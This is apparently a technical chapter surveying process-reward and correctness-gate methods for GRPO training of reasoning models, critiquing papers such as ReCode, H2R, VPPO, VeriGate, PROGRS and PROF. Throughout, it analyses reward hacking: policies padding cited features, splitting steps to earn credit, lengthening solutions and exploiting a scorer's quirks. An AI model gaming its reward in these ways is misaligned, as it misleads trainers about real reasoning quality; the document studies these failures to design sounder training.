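In Cheng and colleagues' stable runs, the trainer combined a PRM's scores with verified answers, but a wrong solution could still earn credit for steps that the PRM scored highly. A correctness gate prevents this by counting the process score, the number that a PRM or judge gives to the written reasoning, only when the final answer is correct.

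The simpler alternative is addition. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes an earlier method that takes a weighted sum of the average step score and a 1 or 0 for correctness. With equal weights, the two rules are

added reward = outcome + process score

gated reward = outcome + 1[correct] × process score

where 1[correct] is 1 if the final answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. Under the gate, a right solution earns 1 plus its score and a wrong one earns nothing.

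*Posterior-GRPO* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula, plus a reward for correct formatting, to train models that write programs. *H2R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) applies it to mathematical proofs with different weights. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) omits the separate outcome term, so a correct solution receives only its process score. In *Posterior-GRPO* and *H2R*, the scorer gives the whole reasoning a single score, and GRPO applies the resulting advantage to every token. The gate therefore determines which rollouts can receive a process reward, but not which of their steps deserved it.

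### The four rollouts under each rule

Suppose a judge that favours fluent writing scores the four solutions to the sum whose answer is 98. It misses that D counts 15 twice, and it marks C down heavily for the slip in its last line.

| Rollout | Final answer | Process score | Added reward | Advantage | Gated reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound throughout | Right | 0.9 | 1.9 | +1.13 | 1.9 | +1.11 |
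| B: two mistakes that cancel | Right | 0.7 | 1.7 | +0.81 | 1.7 | +0.89 |
| C: sound until the last step | Wrong | 0.4 | 0.4 | −1.29 | 0 | −1.00 |
| D: counts 15 twice | Wrong | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.64 | 0 | −1.00 |

Under addition, D's penalty is half of C's because D reads well. Over many updates, this teaches the policy to make its wrong answers sound convincing. The gate removes that incentive by treating all wrong answers alike, but still scores A slightly above B. However, C's three sound steps get the same −1 as its mistake, so a trainer who wants to reward them needs another safeguard against convincing wrong answers.

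### Groups with no right answer

If all the rollouts for a problem are wrong, every gated reward is zero and so is every advantage. Gated rewards therefore provide no learning signal on problems the policy cannot yet solve, which are common in hard training sets. Agrawal and colleagues point out that the update in these groups is not quite zero, because GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model still applies. With no reward to counter this penalty, the policy may lose some of what it has learned.

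Adding the process score would give a signal here, but that score would be the signal's only source. In a group of just C and D, D would get +1 and C would get −1. Agrawal and colleagues accept a version of this risk, since their method uses a PRM only when every answer is wrong.

### Groups with only right answers

When every answer is right, the gate is open for the whole group and the process score again decides everything. Let sᵢ be the score of rollout i, and suppose that the trainer multiplies process scores by a weight λ. Each reward is 1 + λsᵢ, so the advantage is

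Aᵢ = (λsᵢ − λ × mean(s)) / (λ × std(s)) = (sᵢ − mean(s)) / std(s)

The weight λ cancels in these groups when the scores are divided by their standard deviation. As in the *ScalePRM* runs, tiny differences in score become full-sized advantages. If two rollouts score 0.90 and two score 0.88, they get advantages of +1 and −1. Cutting λ from 1 to 0.01 changes nothing, except through the small constant that some software adds to the denominator. Giving an unreliable scorer a low weight therefore offers no protection in these groups.

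Exact ties still give zero advantage, so a judge with three possible scores causes this problem less often than one with a continuous scale. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, avoids it. With λ = 1, Dr. GRPO would give advantages of +0.01 and −0.01 in the example.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter policy explained why an access-control rule had allowed or blocked a request, citing the features of the request that mattered. A program could compute exactly which features the decision depended on, so the researchers knew the true quality of every explanation. The policy almost always stated the right decision, and an outcome reward gave no signal in 137 of 150 training steps.

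They then rewarded the policy with a score that checked whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, but not whether all of them were needed. The policy learned to cite unnecessary features, listing eight in one case where three were enough. On held-out cases, this score ended at 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score raised it to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

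Arunkumar and colleagues did not test a correctness gate, but it could hardly have prevented the padding, because nearly every rollout would have passed it. The size of the harm is uncertain. In ten runs with a second implementation, the final true score was always lower than in the matching run trained on the true score, but only by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original experiments. An imperfect scorer also does not always cause harm. In the one run with a model judge, the true score reached 0.865, because the judge ranked explanations much as the exact program did.

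### Trading accuracy for better scores

The average gated reward of a policy is

P(correct) × (1 + average process score of its correct rollouts)

A policy that is right 90% of the time with an average score of 0.5 gets an average reward of 0.90 × 1.5 = 1.35. One that is right 85% of the time with an average score of 0.7 gets 0.85 × 1.7 = 1.445. Training can therefore favour the less accurate policy. This might happen if fuller explanations get higher scores from the judge but sometimes run past the length limit, or if the policy switches to a method that is easier to present but fails more often.

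The gate does put a floor under the damage, since a policy that is never right earns nothing. Under addition, such a policy could still earn 1 by getting perfect process scores. The weight also matters here, because this trade is between policies and not between the rollouts of an all-right group. In the example, the more accurate policy wins if the process score has a weight below about 0.34. (GRPO's normalisation changes how much each problem counts, so the average reward is only a guide to where training will go.)

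Published gates differ greatly in how much accuracy a policy could give up for higher process scores without losing reward. *StructReward* (2026), a method for models that reason about images and text, gives 0.25 for a right answer and up to 0.75 for matching the steps of a reference solution, plus a consistency bonus of up to 15% of the step reward. The table leaves out rewards for formatting. Its last column gives the accuracy at which a policy with the highest process scores earns the same reward as one that always answers correctly but gets the lowest process scores.

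| Source | Lowest and highest reward for a right answer | Accuracy at which rewards are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | 0.70 and 1.00 | 70% |
| Fan and colleagues | 1.00 and 2.00 | 50% |
| *StructReward* | 0.25 and 1.11 | 22% |

No real policy is likely to reach these extremes, but they show that accuracy can account for a small share of the reward even when the gate gives wrong answers no reward.

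### Right answers with wrong steps

Rollout B is a flawed positive, and it keeps most of its credit under the gate. Its advantage is +0.89, compared with +1 under outcome-only training. A better judge would only partly fix this. If the judge found both of B's mistakes and scored it 0, the four gated rewards would be 1.9, 1.0, 0 and 0, and B's advantage would still be +0.35.

B would be penalised if it were the only unsound rollout in a group whose final answers were all right. If the other three scored 0.9 and B scored 0, B's advantage would be −1.73. Normalisation in such a group magnifies the scorer's correct judgments as well as its mistakes.

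Under the rule in *SCOPE-RL*, a right answer with a process score of 0 gets the same reward as a wrong one. B would therefore lose its credit in any group, but so would a sound solution that the scorer mistakenly gave a 0. Which rule is better depends on how often right answers rest on wrong steps and how reliably the scorer can find those steps.

### ReCode: gating on a program's tests

Fan and colleagues renamed their framework ReCode in a later version of the paper. The policy writes its reasoning and then a program, and it receives the reward for its reasoning only if the program passes all its tests.

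The reward model that scores the reasoning was trained with a contrastive method. A 32-billion-parameter coding model wrote a line of reasoning for each problem, then rewrote it twice, once to improve it and once to damage it, for instance by misstating a constraint or leaving out a necessary step. The reward model learned to score the better text in each pair higher. This needs no human labels, but flaws that a language model inserts on purpose may differ from the policy's own mistakes.

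On about 200 pairs of reasoning texts without such planted flaws, the 7-billion-parameter reward model rated the sounder text higher 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even this test doesn't quite match the scorer's task under the gate, which is to rank the reasoning behind programs that all work. Each test pair instead compares sound reasoning behind a working program with flawed reasoning behind a failing one.

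Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, trained with eight rollouts per problem, averaged 58.5% across several programming benchmarks with ReCode, compared with 54.9% with outcome-only GRPO. The first version of the paper reported 57.4% for ReCode. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems, the reported percentages correspond to 46 of 166 problems solved, up from 39. A separate experiment with Qwen3-4B-Instruct showed a gain of six problems. The same reward model, though trained on programming, also raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on three mathematics benchmarks from 48.0% to 51.5%. Accuracy on MATH-500 did not change, and the gain on AIME 2024 was two problems.

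Fan and colleagues also trained the programming model for 500 steps with two less strict rules. One added the process score whether or not the program worked. The other multiplied the process score by the share of tests passed, so a program that passed 60% of the tests kept 60% of its process reward. Both did worse than the gate on LiveCodeBench, and addition did worst. The process score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps under addition while performance stagnated, but it rose slowly and stayed moderate under the gate. This is good evidence that the gate prevents rapid reward hacking, at least over 500 steps.

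The evidence for better reasoning is much weaker. The ReCode policy's solutions on LiveCodeBench became 23.4% shorter, which is evidence against padding. But the only direct evidence about reasoning quality is one example, in which the ReCode policy's reasoning scored 0.22 and the outcome-only policy's scored 0.06. Those scores came from the reward model used to train the ReCode policy.

The data that motivated the project also suggest that the gate often lets flawed reasoning through. GPT-4o-mini judged the reasoning behind 33,146 programs written by a larger Qwen model. It found flaws in the reasoning for 62% of the programs that passed and 66% of those that failed. The difference is small, though statistically significant because the sample is so large.

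### H2R: a gate and a score from the same judge

Tu and colleagues trained on 105 problems in which two easier questions lead up to a harder one, usually a proof. The prompt included solutions to the easier questions as hints during training, but no hints at test time.

No program can check these proofs, so OpenAI's o3-mini compared each one with a human-written solution, judged it right or wrong, and rated the reasoning from 1 to 5. A right proof rated p received a reward of 0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, p/4), and a wrong one received 0. The same model therefore determined both whether a proof received a reward and how large the reward was. Two of the researchers checked 20 randomly chosen responses and agreed with o3-mini's verdict on 19.

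They compared three rules on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using human-written hints. The soft gate let wrong proofs keep some process reward, and the version with no gate added the two parts of the reward together.

| Rule | Accuracy | Problems solved, of 46 | Wrong responses rated 3 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | 45.65% | 21 | 0% |
| Soft gate | 41.30% | 19 | 18.7% |
| No gate | 39.13% | 18 | 34.2% |

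The order agrees with the ReCode result, but the gaps are only two and three problems. Tu and colleagues sampled two rollouts per problem, and with two rollouts GRPO's normalisation turns any difference in reward into the same pair of opposite advantages. If the ungated rule kept the same weights, a right proof received at least 0.7 and a wrong one at most 0.3, so the right proof got the higher reward in any pair with one of each, with or without the gate. Removing the gate could then matter only when both proofs were wrong, so the comparison tests whether to learn from the judge's ranking of two failed proofs.

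The same reasoning gives a rough idea of the noise. With two rollouts and standard normalisation, changing the value for correctness from 0.6 to 0.5 or 0.7 cannot affect which proof scores higher, so it should not affect training. But accuracy was 42.8% with 0.5 and 42.0% with 0.7, about three to four points below the main result. The hard gate's lead over the soft gate, 4.35 points, is barely larger than this noise.

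Tu and colleagues capped the rating of any wrong proof at 3 on a five-point scale, so the 34.2% is the share of wrong responses that reached the cap. The judge often gave failed proofs at least a middling rating, which isn't always a mistake, since a proof like rollout C may be mostly sound. The 0% for the hard gate presumably reflects the gate setting the scores of wrong proofs to zero. It cannot describe the judge's original ratings, because if no wrong proof had scored 3 or higher, the average rating over all responses could not have exceeded about 3.4, and the paper reports 3.89.

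In the paper, the judge's average rating of reasoning quality rose from 3.21 without a gate to 3.89 with the hard gate, but the same judge supplied the reward. Tu and colleagues also counted features of the text in responses to AIME problems. A policy trained with hints wrote 5.7 intermediate conclusions per response, compared with 2.8 for one trained without them, and its responses were nearly twice as long. These counts don't measure whether the conclusions were correct.

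H2R's overall gains seem to come from the hints. When the researchers kept the gated reward but gave each problem another problem's hints, three models did about as well as the GRPO baseline without hints. H2R therefore offers little evidence that a gated process score improves on checking the answer alone.

### A smooth gate for partly right answers

Answers to some tasks can be partly right. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter agent to answer questions using a search tool. The outcome reward was F1, here a measure from 0 to 1 of how much the agent's answer overlaps with the correct one. The auxiliary terms rewarded answers supported by the retrieved text and penalised excessive searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls.

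With a plain sum, the agent learned to behave well but not to answer correctly. By training step 1,000, its training score had risen to about 0.50, while its share of exactly correct answers had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Doubling the maximum response length did not prevent a collapse, which then came at step 1,416.

Verma then multiplied the auxiliary terms by a smooth gate, g(f) = f × σ(f), where f is the F1 score and σ is the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ). The total reward is f + g(f) × auxiliary terms. Verma argues that a hard gate makes the reward jump at the boundary and does not reward better behaviour when the answer is almost right. The table shows the reward for two invented totals of the auxiliary terms.

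| F1 | Gate | Reward if auxiliary terms total +1 | Reward if they total −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.468 | 1.17 | 0.23 |
| 1.0 | 0.731 | 1.73 | 0.27 |

The gate opens before the answer is fully right, so a half-right answer gets 43% of the auxiliary reward available to a perfect one, and with good behaviour it earns far more than a perfect answer with bad behaviour. Gating the penalties also means that a completely wrong answer loses nothing for a dozen pointless searches, while a right answer loses nearly three quarters of the full penalty. If the penalties totalled more than 1.37, a right answer would score below a completely wrong one.

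Verma reports that the reward hacking stopped with the gate. But in a later ablation, a run without the gate also did not collapse, though it performed worse. The gate therefore probably improved training without being the only thing that prevented collapse. Verma also warns that if nearly every answer is wrong, the gate stays shut and the agent learns nothing from the auxiliary terms. In that case the book recommends starting with supervised examples, giving partial credit or beginning with easier problems.

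Verma measured both accuracy and behaviour, including how often the retrieved text supported the answer. The behaviour measures cover how the agent searches and cites, but not whether its reasoning steps are sound. They can also be misleading, because the measured rate of support was about 88% at training step 1,000 even though accuracy was already falling.

### Giving the process score its own normalisation

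In mixed groups, a gated reward may hardly distinguish one right answer from another. A and B differ by only 0.22 in the first table, because the gap between right and wrong answers accounts for most of the standard deviation. *PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore normalises the outcome and process rewards separately. It computes the usual GRPO advantage from the outcomes, then a second advantage from the process scores of the correct rollouts alone, and adds the two.

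In our example, A and B each get +1 for the outcome. Their process scores of 0.9 and 0.7 become +1 and −1, so A ends with +2 and B with 0. C and D stay at −1. This removes the credit for B's flawed solution. It would also remove the credit for a sound solution that scored 0.88 next to one that scored 0.90, so a scorer's small errors now matter in every group with at least two right answers.

The experiments used a 20-billion-parameter judge that was given a reference solution and rated each response 0, 0.5 or 1. On OlympiadBench, Qwen2.5-7B reached 46.3% with outcome-only training. Training on the judge's ratings alone reached 44.0% and then collapsed to 2.4%. On one problem it could not solve, the collapsed policy drifted each time into the same unrelated exercise about vectors and solved that instead. Multiplying the outcome by the process score, as in *SCOPE-RL*, prevented the collapse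 but reached only 46.7%, 0.4 points above outcome-only training. Normalising the two scores separately gave 51.3%.

ReCode's gate clearly outperformed outcome-only training. One possible reason the two papers' results differ is that ReCode's scorer used a continuous scale, so right answers rarely tied, whereas a three-level judge gives many right answers the same rating. Neither paper tests this explanation.

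Tan and colleagues also tested whether any variation in scores among right answers would be enough. In separate runs, they replaced the judge's ratings with random numbers or response length.

| Signal among right answers | Best accuracy on OlympiadBench | Accuracy at step 1,090 |
|---|---|---|
| None (outcome only) | 45.0% | 43.0% |
| Judge's rating | 50.0% | 49.7% |
| Random, three levels | 42.4% | 37.4% |
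| Random, five levels | 42.9% | 38.5% |
| Length of response | 47.0% | 40.5% |

Random process scores did worse than none, even though only right answers could receive them. Using length as the score helped briefly and then hurt results. The gains therefore depend on what the judge measures. A larger judge with a five-level scale raised the best result to 54.7%, though some of that improvement may come from the judge supplying knowledge the policy lacks.

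Tan and colleagues made the most serious attempt in this group to validate the judge. Three people rated 332 responses with correct answers, and their majority rating matched the judge's for 94.6% of them. Always giving the top rating would have matched for about 72%. But the responses came from Qwen2.5-7B before any reinforcement learning, so the agreement may not hold for a policy that has trained against the judge.

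The evidence about the trained policies' reasoning is indirect. On problems that both policies solved, the one trained with separate normalisation wrote an explicit check of its answer 47.7% of the time, compared with 22.7% for the outcome-only policy. A check can help a reader, but it usually tests the final answer rather than the steps. For example, substituting 98 back into the problem would not reveal that B had left 15 out of the multiples of 5.

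## Can the sound steps of a failed attempt be rewarded safely?

A correctness gate gives no reward to rollout C, whose first three steps are sound, because its last subtraction is wrong. Such failures are common. *Save the Good Prefix* reports that 88% of 3,000 failed rollouts, sampled while training Qwen3-4B-Base, had at least one correct step before the first error. On average, the correct opening made up 34% of the steps. A PRM located the first errors, so these figures depend on its accuracy. In a sample of 300 solutions, the PRM placed the first error at the same step as OpenAI's o1 60% of the time and at an earlier step 25% of the time, which suggests that the true openings may be somewhat longer.

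The developers also tested whether these openings were useful. On 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, all 32 full attempts failed, but at least one continuation from a correct opening reached the answer. The comparison favors the openings because the developers sampled 32 continuations from each one. A problem with 32 failed attempts could therefore get up to 1,024 further tries, and the extra sampling alone might have solved some of the eight.

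### VPPO: paying for the steps before the first error

*Save the Good Prefix* proposes Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), which uses a PRM only to find the first error in a wrong solution. The PRM is Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter model, and the first step that scores below 0.8 counts as the error. Each token then gets a value:

- 1 if the final answer is right;
- α if the final answer is wrong and the token comes before the first error;
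- 0 if the final answer is wrong and the token comes at or after the first error.

The trainer averages these values over each rollout, averages the results over the group, and subtracts that group mean from every token's value. It doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

Suppose α = 0.5, all steps are equally long and the PRM makes no mistakes. C has three sound steps out of four and averages 0.375, while D has two and averages 0.25. With A and B at 1, the group mean is 0.656. The table also shows a group with two copies each of C and D.

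| Steps | Advantage in the group A, B, C, D | Advantage in the group C, C, D, D |
|---|---|---|
| All steps of A and B | +0.34 | Not in this group |
| Sound steps of C and D | −0.16 | +0.19 |
| First error of C or D, and any later steps | −0.66 | −0.31 |

GRPO without the standard deviation would give every step of C and D −0.5 in the first group and zero in the second. Compared with this, VPPO reduces the penalty on sound steps when some rollouts succeed and rewards those steps when none do. For the correct list of multiples of 5, which appears in A, C and D, the total advantage in the first group rises from −0.5 to +0.03. But B's incorrect list still gets +0.34, because VPPO doesn't use the PRM to check rollouts that reach the right answer.

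Sound steps get a positive advantage only when α exceeds the group mean. In a group of eight rollouts where the wrong ones are sound for 34% of their length, this happens when at most three rollouts are right. For Qwen3-4B, which was already instruction-tuned, the developers also set any negative advantage on sound steps to zero. In groups with many right answers, this has the same effect on those steps as *ScalePRM*'s selective advantage.

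The theoretical case for rewarding correct openings is strongest on hard problems. If a problem takes 20 choices between two options and only one sequence is correct, a policy that guesses at random finds it about once in a million attempts, and outcome-only training learns nothing until then. If the trainer rewards every correct opening, the policy can learn the first choice, then the second, and so on. The developers prove that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of choices under outcome-only training, but only roughly in proportion to it when correct openings are rewarded. The proof assumes a detector that never makes a mistake.

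The measured gains are much smaller. The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO without the standard deviation | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 37.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 43.3% | 44.8% |

VPPO gains 1.0 to 1.5 points over the middle column, which is the fairer baseline because both omit the standard deviation. About three quarters of the 8-billion-parameter model's gain comes from one competition, the February 2025 Harvard-MIT tournament. The results with many attempts are more encouraging, since the share of AIME problems solved at least once in 128 tries was 2.5 to 6.6 points higher than with ordinary GRPO. We would expect this if VPPO preserves promising approaches that happened to fail.

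Which tokens receive the credit seems to matter. The developers also tested a reward that rises with the share of correct steps in a wrong solution but applies equally to all its tokens. It did worse than GRPO on both base models and about the same on Qwen3-4B. The size of the credit matters too. Accuracy on Qwen3-4B-Base was almost identical for α between 0.3 and 0.7, but fell to 33.0%, below GRPO, at α = 0.9. At that setting, a policy that starts well but never finishes loses little reward.

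### Step inflation and the shortened prefix

VPPO's first version rewarded everything before the first error, which led to step inflation. For example, C's last step, 63 + 50 − 15 = 88, is wrong as a whole, but if the policy splits it into 63 + 50 = 113 and 113 − 15 = 88, the first half is correct and earns α. The policy learned to split its work this way. In one printed example, it took 26 numbered steps to solve a short problem about composing two functions.

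The developers responded by no longer rewarding the last part of each correct opening. This part is as many tokens long as the question, so a newly split-off step just before the error usually gets no reward. The policy trained this way solved the same problem in four steps. On Qwen3-4B-Base, rewarding the full opening gave an average accuracy of 34.4%, and rewarding the shortened one gave 35.4%. Two other ways of choosing the cut gave 34.5% and 34.9%. The developers compared these options on the benchmarks they report, so the best result may be slightly inflated.

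Shortening the rewarded stretch can leave sound steps unrewarded. If the question is as long as one step, C's third step goes unrewarded and gets the same advantage as C's error, even though it makes the observation D is missing, that 15 is in both lists. The same cut gives some protection against late flags. If the PRM flags D's error one step late, D's false claim that nothing is counted twice also goes unrewarded.

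VPPO's developers think the PRM's only harmful mistake is flagging an error too late, because this rewards a false step. On ProcessBench solutions with wrong answers, the PRM identified the first wrong step 63.2% of the time, flagged an earlier step 25.0% of the time and a later one 7.3% of the time, and found no error in the remaining 4.5%. VPPO gives no reward when the PRM finds no error, since the wrong answer shows that there must be one.

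Early detection can also do harm, because it treats sound steps as errors. In a group where every attempt is wrong, it can make those steps less likely, while outcome-only training would have left them alone. The 7.3% may also be too low for real training, because the developers chose the 0.8 threshold on these same ProcessBench solutions. When they compared the PRM with o1 on solutions from a training run, the PRM was late 9.3% of the time.

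### VeriGate: consulting the PRM only when every answer is wrong

Agrawal and colleagues give the PRM a narrower role in VeriGate. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, VeriGate is ordinary GRPO, and C's sound steps get the same −1 as its error. If every answer is wrong, the trainer adds up the PRM's scores from each step to the end of the solution,

cⱼ = rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + r_S

and then normalises these sums across all the steps in the group:

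Aⱼ = (cⱼ − mean(c)) / std(c)

*DeepSeekMath* does the same two operations in the opposite order, normalising the scores before it adds them up.

The VeriGate experiments test the parts of the method separately. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained on MATH.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO | 26.6% |
| Product of PRM scores as the reward, in every group | 10.0% |
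| Product of PRM scores as the reward, only in all-wrong groups | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step credit in every group | 21.7% |
| VeriGate without summing later scores | 25.3% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Using the PRM only on groups where every answer is wrong makes the largest difference. With this restriction, even the product of the step scores, a disastrous reward on its own, beats GRPO. Giving each step separate credit adds about one more point. VeriGate's lead over Dr. GRPO, which uses no PRM, is also about one point and comes from a single benchmark, AMC.

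Agrawal and colleagues report improvements of about 20% for this model and 12% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but these are averages of relative gains. The 7B model's absolute score rose from 42.0% to 43.6%. About 8 percentage points of its 12% average gain come from solving one more AIME problem, three out of 30 instead of two.

The effect is clearer on problems that give GRPO the least to learn from. Agrawal and colleagues collected 2,969 MATH problems on which every rollout still failed after a pass of GRPO training, then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on those problems alone. It averaged 14.9% with GRPO, 23.4% with the product of PRM scores and 24.7% with VeriGate. These results are good evidence that a PRM can supply a useful signal when every rollout in a group is wrong. But GRPO alone averaged 24.8% when trained on the full dataset, so adding a PRM and training only on the hard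 problems brought no overall gain.

They also checked for reward hacking by scoring the trained policies' solutions with a PRM that had played no part in training.

| Reward used in training | Score from the training PRM | Score from the Math-Shepherd PRM | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of PRM scores | 0.508 | 0.033 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.201 | 0.142 | 1.6% |

The first policy scores much higher on the PRM it trained on and much lower on the other, which is a strong sign that it learned the first PRM's quirks. VeriGate's policy did this less. It is harder to tell whether its reasoning is sounder, because the Math-Shepherd PRM is poor at locating errors and both policies were correct at the same low rate.

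### Does VeriGate's normalisation prevent reward hacking?

Agrawal and colleagues argue that VeriGate is harder to hack because its advantages don't change if every summed score c in a group becomes a·c + b, where a > 0. The proof is correct, since subtracting the mean removes b and dividing by the standard deviation removes a. If every rollout contains the same flattering phrase and every c rises by the same amount, the phrase doesn't change any rollout's advantage.

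This condition is narrow, because the invariance removes a trick's advantage only after the trick has spread to every rollout. A new trick starts in one or two rollouts, which then score higher than the rest of the group, so training reinforces it. Even after the trick has spread, the proof requires an equal change in the sums of the step scores, not in the scores themselves. If a phrase adds 0.1 to the score of every step, the sum for the first step of a four-step solution rises by 0.4 and the sum for the last step by 0.1, so the advantages change.

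Length is a more serious problem. In groups where every answer is wrong, and only there, VeriGate returns to summing positive step scores, which rewarded padding in earlier runs. If a PRM gives every step 0.8, the first step's credit is 3.2 in a four-step solution and 6.4 in an eight-step one. In a group with one of each, the normalised advantages average −0.61 over the short solution and +0.30 over the long one, even though every step got the same score.

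The reported results show no such inflation, perhaps because the 1.5-billion-parameter model could write at most 512 tokens and the 7-billion-parameter model at most 2,048. Agrawal and colleagues analyse the lengths of solutions from the policy trained on the product of scores. Its highly rated wrong solutions had more words and steps than its poorly rated ones. If the PRM tends to overrate long solutions in general, VeriGate's sums would add to that bias.

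The gate also applies the PRM to the problems on which it is least reliable. The PRM's scores separated right from wrong solutions reasonably well on MATH-500, but poorly on OlympiadBench and even worse on DAPO-MATH, where all-wrong groups are especially common.

### PROGRS: ranking the wrong answers against each other

Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, keep the PRM active in every group but try to prevent it from favouring wrong answers as a class. Their method, PROGRS, gives each rollout a single process score S. The advantage is

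A = outcome advantage + λS for a right answer

A = outcome advantage + λ(S − m) for a wrong answer

where m is the mean process score of the group's wrong answers. They call the subtraction outcome-conditioned centring. With the scores from the previous section and λ = 0.5, m is 0.6.

| Rollout | Process score | GRPO | Process score added without centring | PROGRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +1 | +1.45 | +1.45 |
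| B | 0.7 | +1 | +1.35 | +1.35 |
| C | 0.4 | −1 | −0.80 | −1.10 |
| D | 0.8 | −1 | −0.60 | −0.90 |

Wrong answers now get no process reward on average, but D still does better than C because the judge scores its writing higher. PROGRS applies one advantage to the whole rollout, so it cannot reward C's first three steps without also rewarding the fourth. At best, it penalises a mostly sound failed attempt less than a poor one. In an all-wrong group, it makes the better-scored solutions more likely and the others less likely. It doesn't divide the process scores by their standard deviation, so λ keeps its effect and small differences in score stay small.

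The way PROGRS computes S may work against attempts like C. It divides a solution into blocks of three steps and marks down any block whose step scores vary a lot. Two sound steps followed by a clear error, with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, get 0.37 as a block, while three mediocre steps with the same average and no variation get 0.63.

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the hardest MATH problems. With eight rollouts per problem, PROGRS averaged 35.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 30.7% for DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses only outcome rewards. The PROGRS average fell to 32.2% without the centring and to 32.5% without the penalty for uneven scores. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, PROGRS averaged 42.1%, slightly below the 42.6% of the stronger DAPO run. It was ahead on MATH-500, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench but nine points behind on AMC.

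### Does centring leave the average update unchanged?

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that centring is a control variate, a correction that makes an estimate less noisy without changing its average. Their argument relies on the score-function identity. A rollout's score is the direction in which an update would move the policy to make that rollout more likely. The scores average to zero over the rollouts the policy might produce, because the rollouts' probabilities must sum to 1 and so cannot all rise together. Subtracting the same constant from every rollout's advantage therefore doesn't change the average update.

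But PROGRS subtracts m only from the wrong rollouts, and the identity doesn't hold for them alone. If p is the policy's chance of a right answer, the average of z over wrong rollouts is the gradient of the log-probability of being wrong:

E[z | wrong] = ∇log(1 − p) = −∇p / (1 − p)

This is zero only if no small change to the policy would affect its accuracy. For example, a policy might have a single parameter, the log-odds of answering correctly. At p = ½, z is +½ for every right answer and −½ for every wrong one, so it averages zero over all answers but −½ over the wrong ones.

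Wrong answers make up a share 1 − p of the rollouts, so subtracting λm from their advantages changes the average update, per rollout, by

−λm × (1 − p) × E[z | wrong] = λm∇p

(This treats m as fixed; in practice it comes from the same rollouts, which adds a small correction.) Since m is normally positive, centring adds a push towards right answers. In the table, it widens the gap between the average right and wrong advantages from 2.1 to 2.4. *MulFeRL* (2026) gives another way to see the error. It proves that GRPO's update on a mixed group points from the average direction of the wrong rollouts towards the average direction of the right ones. If the wrong rollouts' direction averaged zero, penalising failures would contribute nothing to GRPO on average.

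The mistake doesn't make PROGRS a bad method, because an extra push towards right answers is probably desirable when the process score would otherwise reward wrong ones. But the gain from centring in the ablation may come from this push and not from less noise. One of the paper's comparisons also suggests this. Subtracting the mean score of the whole group, which does leave the average update almost unchanged, gave an average of 29.2% with four rollouts, against 34.4% for PROGRS. The reported 76% fall in variance doesn't show that less noise caused the gain, since it refers to the process scores of wrong rollouts and not to the updates.

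### PROF: using the PRM to choose what to train on

The PRM can select training data instead of supplying rewards. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to decide which rollouts to keep, then trains on those with outcome rewards only. The method, PROF, samples more rollouts than it needs and averages each one's step scores. Among the right answers, it keeps those with the highest averages, and it discards solutions with only one step or too many. PROF-BOTH, one version of the method, keeps the wrong answers with the lowest averages, while another, PROF-POS, chooses wrong answers at random. Both versions keep the numbers of right and wrong answers as equal as possible.

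Suppose PROF-BOTH keeps two of our four rollouts, and the PRM scores sound steps 1 and all steps from the first error onwards 0. Of the two rollouts with correct answers, PROF-BOTH keeps A, which averages 1, and drops B, which averages 0.25. Of the two failures, it keeps D, which averages 0.5, and drops C, which averages 0.75. C's sound steps therefore receive no reward, but they avoid the −1 that GRPO would have given them. Dropping B also removes the reward that its mistaken steps would have received for a correct final answer, which VPPO and VeriGate do not attempt to do.

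Ye and colleagues compared PROF with GRPO and with a weighted sum of outcome and process rewards. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | Weighted sum | PROF-POS | PROF-BOTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

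The weighted sum did worse than GRPO every time, and its solutions became long and repetitive. PROF-POS did better than GRPO every time. PROF-BOTH, which avoids penalizing failed attempts with mostly sound steps, fell below GRPO on the Llama model, whose solutions differ most from those the PRM was built for. Filtering only the wrong answers also helped less than filtering only the right ones. Most of PROF's benefit therefore seems to come from choosing better successful attempts.

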